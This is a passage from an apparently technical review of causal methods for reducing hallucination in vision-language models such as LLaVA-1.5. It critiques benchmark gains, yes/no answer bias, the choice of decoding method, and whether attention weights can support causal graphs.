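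The result is weaker evidence that attention to the system tokens does harm, since removing that attention changed almost nothing. The text sink, like the visual sinks, may contribute little despite its large weight, whereas moving that weight to other tokens amplifies their contributions. If system tokens receive 70% of the attention and the rest is scaled up in proportion, every other weight grows by a factor of 3.3. Multiplying the heads' output by the same factor, with the attention weights unchanged, would test whether the system tokens matter at all.

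The higher scores may also partly reflect a general shift from "yes" to "no". On HallusionBench, a model that always answered "no" would score 57.83%, almost the same as the best intervention. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model got both questions right in a pair with opposite answers. A model that always gives the same answer never gets both right, but one that randomly guesses "yes" with probability p does so with probability p(1 − p), which rises as p approaches one half.

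On Winoground, which tests word order, moving attention from the system tokens to both image and question lowered the share of "yes" answers from 95.38% to 75.38% and raised pair accuracy from 7.38% to 19.50%. Random guessing with the same shares of "yes" would give pair accuracies of 4.4% and 18.6%. On SugarCrepe, which uses slightly altered captions, the model's pair accuracy rose by 10.8 points, compared with 4.9 for random guessing. A fairer comparison than random guessing would be to add a constant to the logit of "no" until the share of "yes" answers matched, because this would keep the information the model already has about each image.

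On MME, where the unmodified model already said "yes" too rarely, the same intervention made it say "yes" even less often and cut accuracy from 78.98% to 72.83%. Chan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the kind of task, because late attention to system tokens favours coarse summaries of the input, which suit many MME questions about landmarks or artworks but not questions about fine detail. In support, they found that image and text vectors became less similar after the intervention. A simple shift towards "no" would also lower accuracy on MME while raising it where the model had said "yes" too often.

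### From a better score to a causal explanation

The methods assume different sources of error, but the reported gains are similar for most of them. The table shows POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 before and after each intervention. For Owl, the first score is for greedy decoding.

| Study | Assumed source of the error | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (CausalMM) | Priors acting through attention and directly on the output | 83.5 → 88.9 | 81.1 → 87.1 | 78.6 → 83.7 |
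| Li and colleagues | Image or text bypassing their combination | 83.5 → 89.1 | 80.0 → 87.5 | 76.0 → 81.7 |
| Yu and colleagues (Owl) | Priors acting only through attention | 83.6 → 90.2 | 84.2 → 88.1 | 80.2 → 90.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Text overriding the image within heads | 83.3 → 90.3 | 81.9 → 88.4 | 79.0 → 84.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | Attention spent on system tokens | 90.4 → 88.7 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 82.2 → 85.1 |

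These graphs can't all be right, because they disagree about how priors affect the output. In Yu and colleagues' graph, priors reach the output only through attention, while Zhou and colleagues' graph also has a direct arrow from the language prior to the output. The gain also doesn't depend on having a graph. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, VTI, which shifts internal vectors without a causal graph, reached 89.5%, 87.4% and 82.6%.

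Even the size of the gains is uncertain. The unmodified model of Chan and colleagues scored about as well as the corrected models of Zhou, Li and their colleagues, probably mostly because of differences in prompts or in how the model's answer was selected. The selection method affected scores in Yu and colleagues' own baselines, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.2 to 6.5 points higher with beam search, a search for the most probable sequence, than with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier tokens.

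This matters for CausalMM because Zhou and colleagues sampled the answers. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by one logit, and scrambling the attention removes the lead. With γ = 1 and a single correction, the lead doubles to two logits, and the probability of sampling "yes" rises from 73% to 88%. The model gives its most probable answer more often, but that answer was already "yes" before the correction. Comparing CausalMM with the unmodified model when both always give their most probable answer would remove this advantage.

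A higher score shows that an intervention is useful under the test conditions. To support a particular graph, researchers need an intervention whose result would differ depending on which graph is correct. Chan and colleagues used such an intervention when they moved the same amount of attention either to the image or to the question. The ablation of conflicting heads was another, and its result did not favour the proposed explanation.

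### Inferring a graph from attention alone

LVLM-Interpret, a visualisation tool that Stan, Aflalo and colleagues released in 2024, infers a causal graph from the attention weights of an ordinary run, rather than assuming a graph and intervening. It treats the weights as coefficients in equations that relate the tokens to one another, and uses them to calculate how strongly the tokens should correlate. It then tests which correlations disappear once other tokens are taken into account, and links the pairs that remain correlated. These links suggest which image tokens led to a given word.

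This inference assumes that attention weights capture how tokens depend on each other, that the relations are roughly linear, and that a correlation of zero means there is no link. Cheng and colleagues cast doubt on the first assumption by proving that attention weights alone can't determine whether the image raises or lowers a word's score, because the value vectors can point either way. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the cup, the cup contributes +0.8 to "red" when its value in that direction is +1 and −0.8 when it is −1, but the attention map is the same. To test whether a word depends on the image tokens that the inferred graph links to it, one could block those tokens and then, for comparison, an equal number of unlinked ones.
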